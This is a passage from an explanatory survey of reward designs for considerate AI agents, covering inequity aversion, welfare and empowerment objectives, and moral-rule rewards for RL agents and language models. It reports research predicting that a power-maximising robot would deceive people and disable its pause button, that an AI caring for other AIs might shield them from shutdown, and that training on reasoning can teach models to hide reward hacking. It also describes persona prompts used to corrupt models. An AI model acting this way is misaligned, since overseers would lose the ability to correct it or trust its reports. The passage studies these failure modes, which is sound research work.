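Instead of adding up everyone's welfare, a reward can penalise differences between people. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from behavioural economics:

own reward − envy × (how far others are ahead, on average) − guilt × (how far others are behind, on average)

"Envy" and "guilt" are weights the designer chooses. Since rewards arrive at different times, each agent compares running totals in which older rewards count for less. Every agent can see the other agents' totals.

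If the delivery robot takes the direct route, it gets 6 and the worker gets −6, a gap of 12. If it takes the detour, it gets 4 and the worker gets 0, a gap of 4. If we subtract the gap times a guilt weight g from the robot's reward, the direct route is worth 6 − 12g and the detour is worth 4 − 4g, so the robot takes the detour when g is above 1/4.

But the result changes if the worker starts with 20 points. If the robot takes the direct route, the worker ends up with 14 points and the robot is behind by 8. If it takes the detour, the worker keeps all 20 and the robot is behind by 16. The envy term gives the robot an extra reason to block the corridor, because harming the worker narrows the gap. A penalty for inequality can therefore push an agent to harm people who are doing well.

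Hughes and colleagues tested the formula with groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from the water supply, which earns the cleaner nothing. Guilt made the agents cooperate more, but envy did not. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many in one area. Guilt helped slightly when all five agents had it. Envy helped much more, even when only one agent had it, because envious agents fined those who took too much.

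In both games, selfish behaviour earns reward immediately and does its damage later. The gap between the agents' rewards also appears immediately, so penalising that gap can give an agent a signal long before the apples run out. The best results came with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. That guilt weight is far too low to make the delivery robot take the detour.

An agent can't see a running total of other people's rewards, so *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) replaces the totals with estimates. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies this model to what others observe and do. The estimates go into the same formulas for inequity aversion or for simple benevolence, which rewards an agent when the others do well on average.

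Here are the results for five agents in their version of Cleanup:

| Agents | Apples for the group | Apples for the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolent, seeing true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolent, using estimates | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse, seeing true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, using estimates | 1,353 | 252 |

Benevolent agents that saw true rewards picked the most apples, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. Adding up welfare has this weakness because the total is the same however the agents divide it.

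Inequity-averse agents did better with estimates of others' rewards than with the true rewards. The estimates also took account of what others were likely to earn next. Mohamed and colleagues think this helped because an agent that cleans looks poor just before the apples grow, and an agent penalized too heavily for being ahead stops eating. They did not test this explanation directly. When agents could see only part of the map, the same forward-looking estimates made cooperation collapse, and the inequity-averse agents earned nothing.

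Estimates worked less well in Commons Harvest, a game about restraint. Benevolent agents picked 657 apples with true rewards and 416 with estimates, while selfish agents picked 211. A control that only rescaled each agent's own reward left the poorest agent with 31 apples, more than it got with either kind of benevolent agent. A better result for the poorest agent therefore isn't always evidence of concern for others.

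Mohamed and colleagues also ran a test in which two of the five Cleanup agents valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1, which made the estimates wrong. Under inequity aversion, the poorest agent still earned more with these estimates (224 points) than with true rewards (117). However, all five agents were still rewarded for apples. The method cannot value something that the agent itself is never rewarded for, such as a worker's wish for privacy. It would also do little to protect that privacy, because during training each agent receives everything that the others observe and do.

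### Paying the agent to take care

A designer can also leave the agent selfish and have somebody pay it to avoid harm. Economists call uncompensated effects on other people externalities. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) models an agent and a "principal" who is affected by the agent's actions and can offer a payment for each one. The agent gains whatever the principal pays, so a payment changes their combined welfare only if it changes what the agent does.

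To make an agent choose an action, a principal must pay it at least the return it gives up by doing so. The delivery robot gives up 6 − 4 = 2 by taking the detour. If the worker is the principal, they lose 6 when the robot takes the direct route and 2 when they pay for the detour. Paying leaves the worker 4 better off, which is also how much better the detour is for the worker and robot combined. A purely selfish principal will therefore choose the best option overall.

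The principal doesn't need to know the agent's reward function. In the first phase of Helou's method, the principal searches for the right payment by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. If the agent ignores an offer of 1 and accepts 3, the right payment lies between them. In the second phase, the principal uses these payments to steer the agent while learning which actions are best. Helou proved that the average welfare lost per episode shrinks towards zero over time, provided the agent learns well enough from its rewards and keeps returning to every state.

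Helou also simulated an agent travelling along a line. It could move fast and cause heavy pollution, move slowly and cause less, or take a detour that reduced existing pollution but lowered its own reward. The agent was rewarded only for arriving quickly, while the pollution harmed the principal. Without payments, the agent nearly always chose the fast option. With a fixed subsidy to offset what it lost by taking the detour, it took more detours early in each episode, pollution fell and combined welfare rose. Because the subsidy was set in advance, the simulation did not test the two-phase method.

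A fixed subsidy can also be wasteful. If the delivery robot gets 3 points for every detour, the detour is worth 7 and the direct route 6, even when the corridor is empty.

Payment also raises the question of who should bear the cost. The worker now pays 2 to use a corridor that was free before the robot arrived. Charging the robot 6 for blocking it would lead to the same detour, but at the owner's expense. Combined welfare is the same either way, so it doesn't show which arrangement is fairer. The combined total also leaves out anyone who is neither the agent nor the principal, such as a visitor who uses the corridor once.

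### Whose welfare, and in what units?

A wrong estimate of people's welfare can harm the people it is meant to protect. If a is 1 and the robot estimates that blocking the corridor lowers the worker's welfare by only 1, it values the direct route at 5 and takes it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The worst-case form helps only with possibilities the designer has listed, and it gives a one-in-a-million possibility as much influence as a likely one.

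One of their variants rewards the agent according to the probability that the next person will be able to start their task, so it doesn't need an estimate of how much the task is worth to them. In a simulated mail room, an agent had to leave a key in one of three places. With a caring coefficient of 1, it chose the nearest, which only 40% of the possible next users could enter. With a coefficient of 5, it chose a place that 80% could enter, and with 25, it walked to one that everyone could reach.

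Comparing welfare between people is harder, because better observation alone isn't enough. If the worker's losses were recorded on a scale with numbers ten times as large, the direct route would return 6 − 60a, and the robot would take the detour once a exceeded 1/30. The coefficient a both converts the worker's units into the robot's and sets how much the worker matters, so nobody can tell from a value of 0.1 alone whether a robot is considerate.

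Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that designers might use the coefficients to put everyone on a common scale, but say the right values may be hard to determine. One method, scoring each person's best outcome as 1 and their worst as 0, can hide differences in how badly people are affected. If a blocked corridor is the worst thing that could happen to either of two people, it would count equally for both, even if it lowers one person's welfare by 6 and the other's by 1.

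Somebody also has to choose whose welfare counts and how much. In another of their simulations, an agent and two people, called Alice and Bob in a later paper, walk to an exit, and the shortest path crosses Alice's garden. Alice loses 20 points each time someone crosses it. The agent gives Bob's welfare the same weight as its own, and its behavior depends on the coefficient for Alice's welfare. At 0, it walks through the garden, and at 1, it goes around. At 10, it also gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which saves Alice 20 points by keeping Bob out but makes him take the longer path.

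A negative coefficient on someone's welfare would make an agent try to harm them. Concern for the wrong party can also be dangerous. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an AI agent that cares about other AI agents may have a motive to shield them from monitoring, correction or shutdown.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) returned to these questions in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, which considers people with different values. They argue that an agent should pursue its goals in a way that helps to maximise the welfare of the whole group and protects people's ability to act, but that it doesn't have to adopt everyone's preferences or follow every social norm. They suggest separate coefficients for different people or subgroups, and voting to combine the values of people within a subgroup. Most voting methods use only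 each person's ranking of the options, so they don't require comparing units of welfare between people in a subgroup, but someone still has to compare one subgroup with another.

Alamdari and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to whoever would fare worst, without ignoring everyone else. In the trolley example, if the person who fares worse gets a weight of 0.7 and the other gets 0.3, leaving the trolley by the nurse's ward scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 14 = 4.9, which is higher than the 4 for the cleaner's cupboard. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the ward scores 3.6, so the cupboard scores higher. The formula provides no basis for choosing between these weights. They offer their proposal as a possible first step and say it doesn't resolve how to define alignment with many people's values.

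## Protecting people's ability to pursue their own goals

A reward that counts other people's welfare works only as well as the agent's estimate of what those people want. A designer can remove the need for that estimate by basing the reward on what people are able to do. The delivery robot then doesn't need to know whether the worker in the corridor is heading for the ward, the canteen or the lift. It loses reward for blocking the corridor because the worker can no longer reach any of them. Attainable utility preservation, one of the side-effect penalties, also measures abilities, but it measures the agent's rather than other people's.

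*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) describes a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to wherever it thinks they are going, or move the objects and let them walk. Rewarding the robot based on what the person is able to do favours moving the objects, which helps even if the robot would have guessed the wrong destination.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the standard measure, called empowerment, in 2005. It is the channel capacity between a person's actions and later states, meaning the largest amount of information, in bits, that the actions can carry about what happens afterwards. Over T steps from state s, it is

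E(s) = max over p of [H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)]

Here A is a sequence of T actions, S is the state they lead to, and p gives the probability of each sequence. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. H(S | s) is large if the person's actions could lead to many different states. H(S | A, s) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known, so subtracting it removes the uncertainty due to chance or other people. The calculation uses the p that gives the highest value, even if nobody would act that way.

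If outcomes don't depend on chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about. A worker who can reach any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and a robot that blocks the way to four of them reduces this to 2. Two lift buttons that both send the lift to a random floor give the worker 0 bits, because the choice of button doesn't affect the chance of reaching any floor.

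Empowerment is hard to compute because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. With five possible actions per step, there are nearly ten million sequences of ten actions. The standard method for computing empowerment, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, can't handle many states or long horizons. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) replaces the world's dynamics with a linear approximation. Du and colleagues simulate random actions and measure how widely the end states vary.

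*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) drops the maximum and uses the person's actual behaviour, which is easier to estimate. But this "effective empowerment" depends on habits as well as options, so a worker who always does the same thing in the same situation scores 0, however many options they have.

Empowerment is also hard to interpret, because it counts states whether or not anyone would want them. Myers and colleagues proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment guarantees people a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states and that people can eventually reach every state. The first assumption fails in a hospital, for example, where far more people want to get to the canteen than to any particular spot in a corridor.

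### Assistants that increase empowerment

Du and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid where heavy blocks surrounded a person. A robot that guessed the person's goal from two candidates, one of them correct, always got the person there, in 2.6 steps on average. When it treated every square as a candidate, it succeeded only half the time, because it sometimes put a block on the goal. A robot that maximised empowerment always succeeded but took 4.8 steps.

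Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a coding assistant. They trained it to write code that a language model could easily predict and to stop where the programmer had a real choice to make. In a study with 18 programmers, 14 preferred it to the same model without this training, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. Programmers accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other version's. The study covered only competitive programming problems. The training measured how predictable the next piece of code was rather than what the programmer could go on to do, so the result is only indirect evidence for empowerment.

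Empowering one person can reduce what others can do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 400 small generated grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. The table shows how often this assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
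|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander to keep them out of the way. In another environment, a box trapped the bystander in a corner and the assistant left it there. Leaving the box there counts as disempowerment only because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved it, so the percentages depend on using random behavior as the baseline.

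Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In 52% of the 106 worlds where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. The user earned less reward. The method also doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

### Counting goals instead of states

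*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents an objective that counts the goals each person can attain and combines the results across people. Their *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) revises the theory and derives most of the formulas from explicit requirements. A robot with this objective has no task reward. It needs a model of how people would act with each possible goal, but forms no beliefs about which goals they actually have.

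A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted, and every state must belong to at least one goal. The first quantity is a person's capability C to attain goal g from state s:

C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g; otherwise γₕ × the average of C(s′, g)

If the world reaches a final state outside g, C is 0. C is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay by γₕ. With γₕ = 0.9, a worker who has a 50% chance of reaching the ward in exactly three steps has a capability of 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.36. The average includes the person's own mistakes, so a door the worker would rarely manage to open adds little to C. The requirements allow other formulas for C, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest for pragmatic reasons.

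A person's individual power I combines their capabilities for all goals:

I = log₂ of the sum over g of C(s, g)^ζ

Suppose the exponent ζ (zeta) is 2 and discounting is negligible. A worker who can certainly reach any of four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the robot reduces the worker's chance of reaching two of the rooms to 50% each, the worker has log₂(1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 1.32 bits. With an exponent of 1, the worker would have 1.58 bits.

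Several requirements produce this formula:

- Goals that are equally attainable in two situations must not affect which situation ranks higher, and unreachable goals must add nothing. The formula therefore has to add up a separate term for each goal.
- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, which rewards reliability. Delaying every goal equally must not change any ranking. Together these force a power of C with an exponent above 1.
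- Power in two unrelated settings must add up, which forces the logarithm.

The exponent of 2 is also a choice. If each of four outcomes happens a quarter of the time whatever the person does, an exponent of 2 gives −2 bits, compared with 2 bits for full control.

### Combining people, time and chance

The power of everyone at one moment is

P = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξ·I)

where ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = −log₂(¼ + ¼) = 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, P = −log₂(⅛ + ½) ≈ 0.68, even though the total is still 4 bits.

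Heitzig and Potham require that adding someone with unlimited power leaves P unchanged, that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, and that delaying everyone's goals equally leaves rankings unchanged. Only the exponential form meets these requirements along with the usual conditions that everyone counts alike and more power is better.

The 2026 theory permits any ξ above 0, but the 2025 paper recommends at least 1. Reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 takes away their last choice between two certain goals. With ξ = 1, raising one other person's power from 1 bit cannot make up for this loss, however large the increase, but raising two others from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each can. With ξ = 2, even raising three others from 1 bit to unlimited power is not enough.

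P also falls as the group grows. A third person with 2 bits would lower P from 1 to 0.42, so scores for groups of different sizes aren't comparable. Heitzig and Potham expect very large applications to raise difficulties with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human.

Long-term power L combines the values of P at every step from now on:

L = −log₂ of the average of (the sum over u of γᵣᵘ · 2^(−η·Pᵤ))^ρ

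Here u counts steps into the future, γᵣ is the robot's discount factor, and the average is over the possible futures. The requirements also allow an objective that ignores or even favours unevenness over time. Heitzig and Potham chose to penalise unevenness by making η (eta) positive, and uncertainty by making ρ (rho) positive. With η = ρ = 1 and no discounting, L is 0 if P is 1 at each of two steps, and about −0.32 if P is 2 at the first step and 0 at the second.

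Finally, the robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β·Q), where Q is the long-term power expected after that action. With β = 5, an action worth one bit more is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, which a robot maximising it could damage. But the robot may then choose a bad action by chance. The 2025 paper notes that it would even have some probability of flipping a switch that destroys the world.

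This objective does not reward deliveries themselves, so the delivery robot would deliver a parcel only if that increased what people could do. Heitzig and Potham also suggest giving an agent an ordinary task and forbidding actions that are likely to reduce people's aggregate power in the long run.

### Predicted behaviour

Heitzig and Potham worked out what the robot would do in several very simple situations. In one, it can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the robot commits to a task for each button and the person makes no mistakes, the person has 1 bit of power. If it does A whichever button the person presses, the person has 0 bits. If the buttons have no labels, the person has to guess and has −1 bit. The robot therefore labels the buttons and follows the labels.

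The robot also asks for confirmation before acting on an order. If people give the wrong answer 10% of the time and γₕ is 0.99, the person's capability is 0.89 without confirmation, 0.964 if the robot asks once more, and 0.958 if it asks twice more. The formula in the 2025 paper left out the delay from the first round of questions, so it predicted two extra questions instead of one.

A robot that maximised channel capacity would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's robot offers about

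(e^βₕ − 1) / (ζ − 1)

options, where βₕ measures how reliably the person chooses what they want. With βₕ = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19. Heitzig and Potham say this avoids overwhelming people, but the person in this example would pick the option they wanted only about 53% of the time. With five options they would succeed 83% of the time, yet the formula gives them less power, 1.8 bits instead of 2.4.

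### Manipulation, off-switches and other faults

The robot can gain by deceiving people. An example in the 2025 paper resembles two people meeting in a narrow corridor, where each can push ahead or give way. If both push, each reaches their destination with probability 1/6. If only one pushes, that person always succeeds and the other succeeds with probability 1/3. If both give way, each succeeds with probability 3/4.

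A person who expects the other to push does better by giving way, so the robot can get both to give way by making each believe the other will push. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this gives P ≈ −1.8, compared with −3.3 when their beliefs are accurate and only one gives way. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot's model predicts.

The robot may also prevent people from pausing it. It usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. In a 2026 example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves its pause button working only if it expects the person to press it on fewer than about one in 11 opportunities. This is a serious weakness, because people are most likely to want to pause a robot when something has gone wrong. A robot that overestimates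 how much it helps also has more reason to disable the button.

Other predicted faults are less dramatic:

- **Gaining power:** A robot that does research may learn more that only it can use than it can pass on to people.
- **Withholding risky things:** In one example, the robot supplies a pill that causes a permanent coma only if the chance of the person taking it is below about one in a million per step. The same trade-off applies to things people do want, such as motorcycles.
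- **Unequal shares:** The robot usually divides resources equally, but may give everything to one person if power rises steeply enough with resources.
- **Dependence:** People may come to rely on the robot. Designers could discourage this by having it plan as if it might break down or turn against people.

The result also depends on how the designer lists the goals. If the canteen is one of four destinations the worker can reach with certainty, the worker has 2 bits. If the designer counts each of the canteen's four dishes as a goal, the worker has seven goals and 2.8 bits, and the robot has more reason to keep the way to the canteen clear. Heitzig and Potham suggest making every state a goal, but the count then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

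Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether manipulation or refusing to be paused should count as undesirable, because their robot does these things only when they increase aggregate human power. That defence depends on their measure of power being right, and they expect the measure to miss some aspects of it.

### Tests so far

The only simulation of the objective is in the 2025 paper. A locked door separated a simulated person from part of a small grid, and the robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

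The simulation included only one person, so it could not test the formula for combining people's power, and it gave the robot no pause button to disable. The 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves methods for larger worlds to a companion paper. Heitzig and Potham were unsure whether the robot's learning would stabilise in larger worlds, because each change in its behaviour alters people's power and therefore the robot's reward. They call for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings, and for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

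## Moral rules and social norms as reward terms

A designer who rewards an agent for people's welfare or power needs a model of what people want or can do, but a rule can require much less. To follow the rule "Don't block someone who gave way to you last time", the delivery robot only needs to remember its last meeting with the worker. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether rules, results or good character matter most, and a designer can turn a simple version of each view into a reward.

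### Three moral theories as rewards

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) uses moral rules as reward terms in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. A player always gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. In the iterated version, they play many rounds, so each can react to the other's earlier choices.

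Each moral agent learns from one of these rewards instead of its own points:

- **Utilitarian:** its own points plus the other player's.
- **Rule-based:** −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- **Equality, a virtue:** 1 − |own points − other's points| / (own points + other's points).
- **Kindness, a virtue:** 5 for cooperating, and 0 otherwise.

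The table shows what each reward gives when the other player cooperated in the previous round.

| Agent's move / other's move | Own points | Utilitarian | Rule-based | Equality | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Cooperate / defect | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Defect / cooperate | 4 | 5 | −5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Defect / defect | 2 | 4 | −5 | 1 | 0 |

The utilitarian reward is a welfare term with a caring coefficient of 1. The rule-based and kindness rewards are action-based. The equality reward is outcome-based, and it is as high when both players defect as when both cooperate.

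Tennant and colleagues had simple learning agents play 10,000 rounds in pairs, and repeated each pairing 100 times. By the end, the utilitarian, rule-based and kind agents always cooperated with one another. They also kept cooperating with a selfish agent that defected against them every time. The utilitarian agent did so because, as the table shows, cooperating adds a point to the total whatever the other player does, even when the agent gets 1 point and the other player gets 4. The rule-based agent was allowed to defect against a defector, but its reward was 0 either way, so it had no incentive to defect.

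Equality agents defended themselves against the selfish agent, but they ended up defecting against each other in half of the runs and took advantage of cooperative agents in 15–20% of them. With longer training, they slowly learned to cooperate. An agent that weighted equality and kindness equally behaved almost exactly like a kind one and was just as easy to exploit.

The amount of exploitation also depended on the game. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where both players do worst if both defect, selfish agents exploited the cooperative ones in a little over half of the runs. A delivery robot trained to be kind in this sense would step aside for everyone and might never reach its destination in a busy corridor.

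### Fine-tuning a language model

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used similar rewards to fine-tune Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. The prompt described the game without naming it and called the moves "action1" and "action2". The opponent played tit for tat, copying the model's previous move.

A model rewarded for its own points learned to defect, while one rewarded for the players' combined points learned to cooperate. A third model, trained on a rule against defecting on a player who had just cooperated, almost never broke it. A fourth was rewarded for its own points, minus 3 whenever it broke the rule. It defected about half the time but still kept the rule. In this version of the game, defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points, or 1 after the penalty, while mutual cooperation earned 3. With a penalty below 1, breaking the rule would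 have earned more in that round than cooperating.

Moral rewards could also change a model that had already learned to play selfishly. After 500 training episodes in which it was rewarded for its own points, then 500 with a moral reward, the model played later test games much like one trained on the moral reward alone.

Tennant and colleagues then tried the models on four other games, with new names for the moves. The rule-trained model nearly always followed its rule. The utilitarian model always cooperated, even in a game where getting the highest total required defecting. In the training game, "always cooperate" and "maximise the total" lead to the same behaviour, and the model had apparently learned to always cooperate, which is the simpler policy. Its behaviour also changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the two original names, so part of what it had learned depended on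 those words.

The rule also needs less information. To calculate the utilitarian reward, a designer has to know both players' points or estimate them well, but the rule requires only the other player's last move.

### Rewarding actions or reasoning

A designer can reward a language model for its moral reasoning as well as its choices. An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, trained models this way on written dilemmas. On dilemmas unlike those in training, the score for agreement with rule-based ethics rose by 0.450, to 0.657, and training towards utilitarian ethics also worked. Training towards virtue ethics was harder, though kindness had been easy enough to define when there were only two possible moves.

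Singh's *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (September 2026) compares action-level and reasoning-level rewards when somebody tries to persuade the model to abandon its morals. Singh trained three models on the prisoner's dilemma. The action-level reward was a model's game points plus half of a moral score for its move. The reasoning-level reward was its game points plus half of a score from 0 to 4 that another language model gave its written reasoning.

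The tests used short stories with four possible choices, such as selling medicine at a loss to a poor family or serving a rich customer first. Singh then added instructions telling the model to adopt one of five immoral personas, including a hard-nosed pragmatist, an eminent expert who dismissed morality as a bias, and a scheming character from a television series. Each choice had a score from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more ethical choices.

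The table shows how much the average score of the largest model, Gemma 2 27B, rose under the five attacks. The first test used 30 stories, and the second used 205 stories and five training runs. For most of the trained models in the second test, a quarter of the training episodes also included personas.

| Training | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.162 | +0.175 |
| Game points only | +0.153 | – |
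| Random reward, with personas | – | +0.168 |
| Action-level moral reward | +0.032 | +0.045 |
| Reasoning-level moral reward | +0.031 | +0.030 |

Both moral rewards made the model much harder to corrupt. They did equally well in the first test, and the reasoning-level reward did better in the second. A random reward with the same exposure to personas had almost no effect, so that exposure does not explain the improvement.

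The comparison between the two moral rewards is less clear. The untrained model already cooperated in over 95% of rounds, so only 10 of 3,040 training samples in the second test earned a positive action-level reward. The reasoning-level reward gave every sample a score. Its advantage may therefore come from more frequent feedback, or from the trained model learning what the judging model scores highly. Singh did not check those scores against human moral judgements. On the two smaller models, neither reward was reliably better than the other.

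Moral training also lowered the large model's accuracy on a separate set of questions about whether actions were wrong or excuses reasonable, from 78% to 66.5% with either reward. In the first test, the television character still nearly quadrupled the reasoning-trained model's score, from 0.032 to 0.125.

As an earlier section described, rewarding a model's reasoning may change what it writes but not what it does. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that training pressure on a model's reasoning can teach it to hide its reward hacking instead of stopping. Singh found a possible case in a 2-billion-parameter model. The judge gave its reasoning nearly the same score every time, so the reward could favour moral language without favouring moral choices.

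### Norms learned from stories

Before language models could act as judges, researchers tried to have programs learn social norms from text so that nobody had to write them all down. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Nahian, Frazier and colleagues started with a program that classified descriptions of behaviour as normal or not. It had learned from *Goofus and Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which one boy behaves badly and the other well.

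Their agents played in three text-based worlds, where every action is a short sentence that the classifier can read. Each agent had a task reward and a second reward based on the classifier's judgement. In its simplest form the combination is

r(s, a, s′) + w·n(a)

where n(a) is the classifier's score for the action and w is its weight. Unlike safe shaping, this term is meant to change which behaviour ranks highest. Nahian and colleagues mainly used the second signal to adjust how likely the agent was to choose each action. The resulting agents still did their tasks, and people saw their behaviour as more in keeping with social norms.

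In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used 25 text adventure games in which earlier researchers had labelled thousands of morally significant events. Their agent used a language model trained on social norms to narrow its choice of actions. Compared with strong earlier methods, it behaved harmfully 25% less often and did 4% better at the games.

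These results show that norms learned from text can carry over to new situations, at least when those situations are also described in text. A delivery robot would first need a system that describes the corridor in words. The description would have to mention the worker, because "drive down the corridor" sounds harmless on its own. The norms also depend on who wrote the stories, and American children's comics probably contain little about who should give way to whom in a hospital.

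### When the task is worth more than the rule

Suppose the robot has a rule against entering an occupied corridor, and the detour now takes so long that it misses a deadline. The robot has to choose one of the two routes. By the detour it earns nothing for the delivery and loses 6 points for its steps. By the direct route it earns the delivery reward D, loses 4 points for its steps, and pays a penalty p for breaking the rule. It therefore breaks the rule whenever

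D − 4 − p > −6, or D > p − 2

With p = 15, the robot keeps the rule when D is 10, because breaking it returns −9 and keeping it returns −6. When D is 100, the direct route returns 81, so the robot breaks the rule. If the penalty applies only when somebody notices the breach, it is even weaker, because the expected penalty is p times the chance of being noticed.

The 3-point penalty in the first section was enough only because the robot could still earn its delivery reward by taking the detour. Following the rule reduced its reward by 2 points in that case, but now reduces it by D + 2. A designer who sets p by watching ordinary deliveries therefore learns nothing about what the robot will do when a delivery matters more.

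A huge penalty creates a different problem. Suppose p is a million and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will step into an empty corridor as the robot enters it. The expected penalty for entering is 100 points, so the robot will avoid the corridor even if that means missing the deadline on a 10-point delivery.

Designers have two main alternatives to adding everything up.

| Method | How the robot chooses | When it enters an occupied corridor | If every route breaks a rule |
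|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Highest task reward minus penalties | When D > p − 2 | It weighs the breaches against the task |
| Strict priority | Best moral reward, then best task reward | Never, if another route is free | It picks the least serious breach |
| Hard prohibition | Best task reward among permitted actions | Never | It has no permitted action |

Under strict priority, the agent first finds the policies with the best moral reward and uses the task reward only to choose among them. This is the reverse of Saisubramanian and colleagues' approach to side effects, which put the task first. No delivery reward can outweigh a breach, but any difference in moral reward, however small, also outweighs the entire task. If the direct route has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach and the detour has a 1 in 20,000 chance, the robot takes the detour and misses every deadline. A designer can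 avoid this by treating small differences as ties, but then has to decide how small a difference must be to count as a tie.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) raise another objection in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, where they discuss work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that gives an agent several moral rewards in a fixed order of importance. But most philosophers think a moral consideration's importance depends on the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet someone, but a different promise might matter more than a small benefit to a child. For the robot, keeping out of people's way usually matters more than speed, but not when the parcel is blood for an operating theatre.

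Knoks and Slavkovik also argue for keeping the moral reward separate from the task reward, whatever method combines them. Their example is an agent that Noothigattu and colleagues trained to play a version of the video game Pac-Man without eating ghosts. One part of the system learned from the ordinary game rewards, and the other from demonstrations of good behaviour. The reward learned from the demonstrations was strongly negative for eating ghosts, but also positive for winning. Because this reward mixes morality with success at the game, a high score doesn't show that the agent behaved well. If the delivery robot's designers record its rule penalties separately, they can at least see how often it breaks the rule to make a delivery.

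A hard prohibition is simpler. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) formulates it as choosing the most valuable action within an acceptable region. This works as long as at least one action is acceptable. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) describes an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot stands still, leaving its human colleagues in danger, because any move is likely to break one of its laws. Experimenters have seen similar deadlocks in real "ethical" robots. Ranking the rules would break the deadlock, but people disagree about the ranking.

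### Learning the tradeoff from experience

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask what happens if an agent learns to balance its task against a rule from the rewards people give it. In their model, many copies of one agent face the same choice between a task action and a conduct action, which follows the rule. Only the copies that took the rewarded action produce new copies. This loosely resembles how developers keep the versions of a model that do well and drop the rest.

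Suppose people reward the task action in 80% of generations and the conduct action in the other 20%. A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of reward, 80%. But if every copy does this, the whole population dies out the first time people reward conduct. If a share f of the copies chooses the task and p is the share of generations that reward it, the long-run growth rate is

log m + p·log f + (1 − p)·log(1 − f)

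where m is the number of new copies that each successful copy produces. This is highest when f = p, so 80% of the copies should choose the task and 20% should follow the rule. A population split 90 to 10 would be only about 1% as large as the best one after 100 generations.

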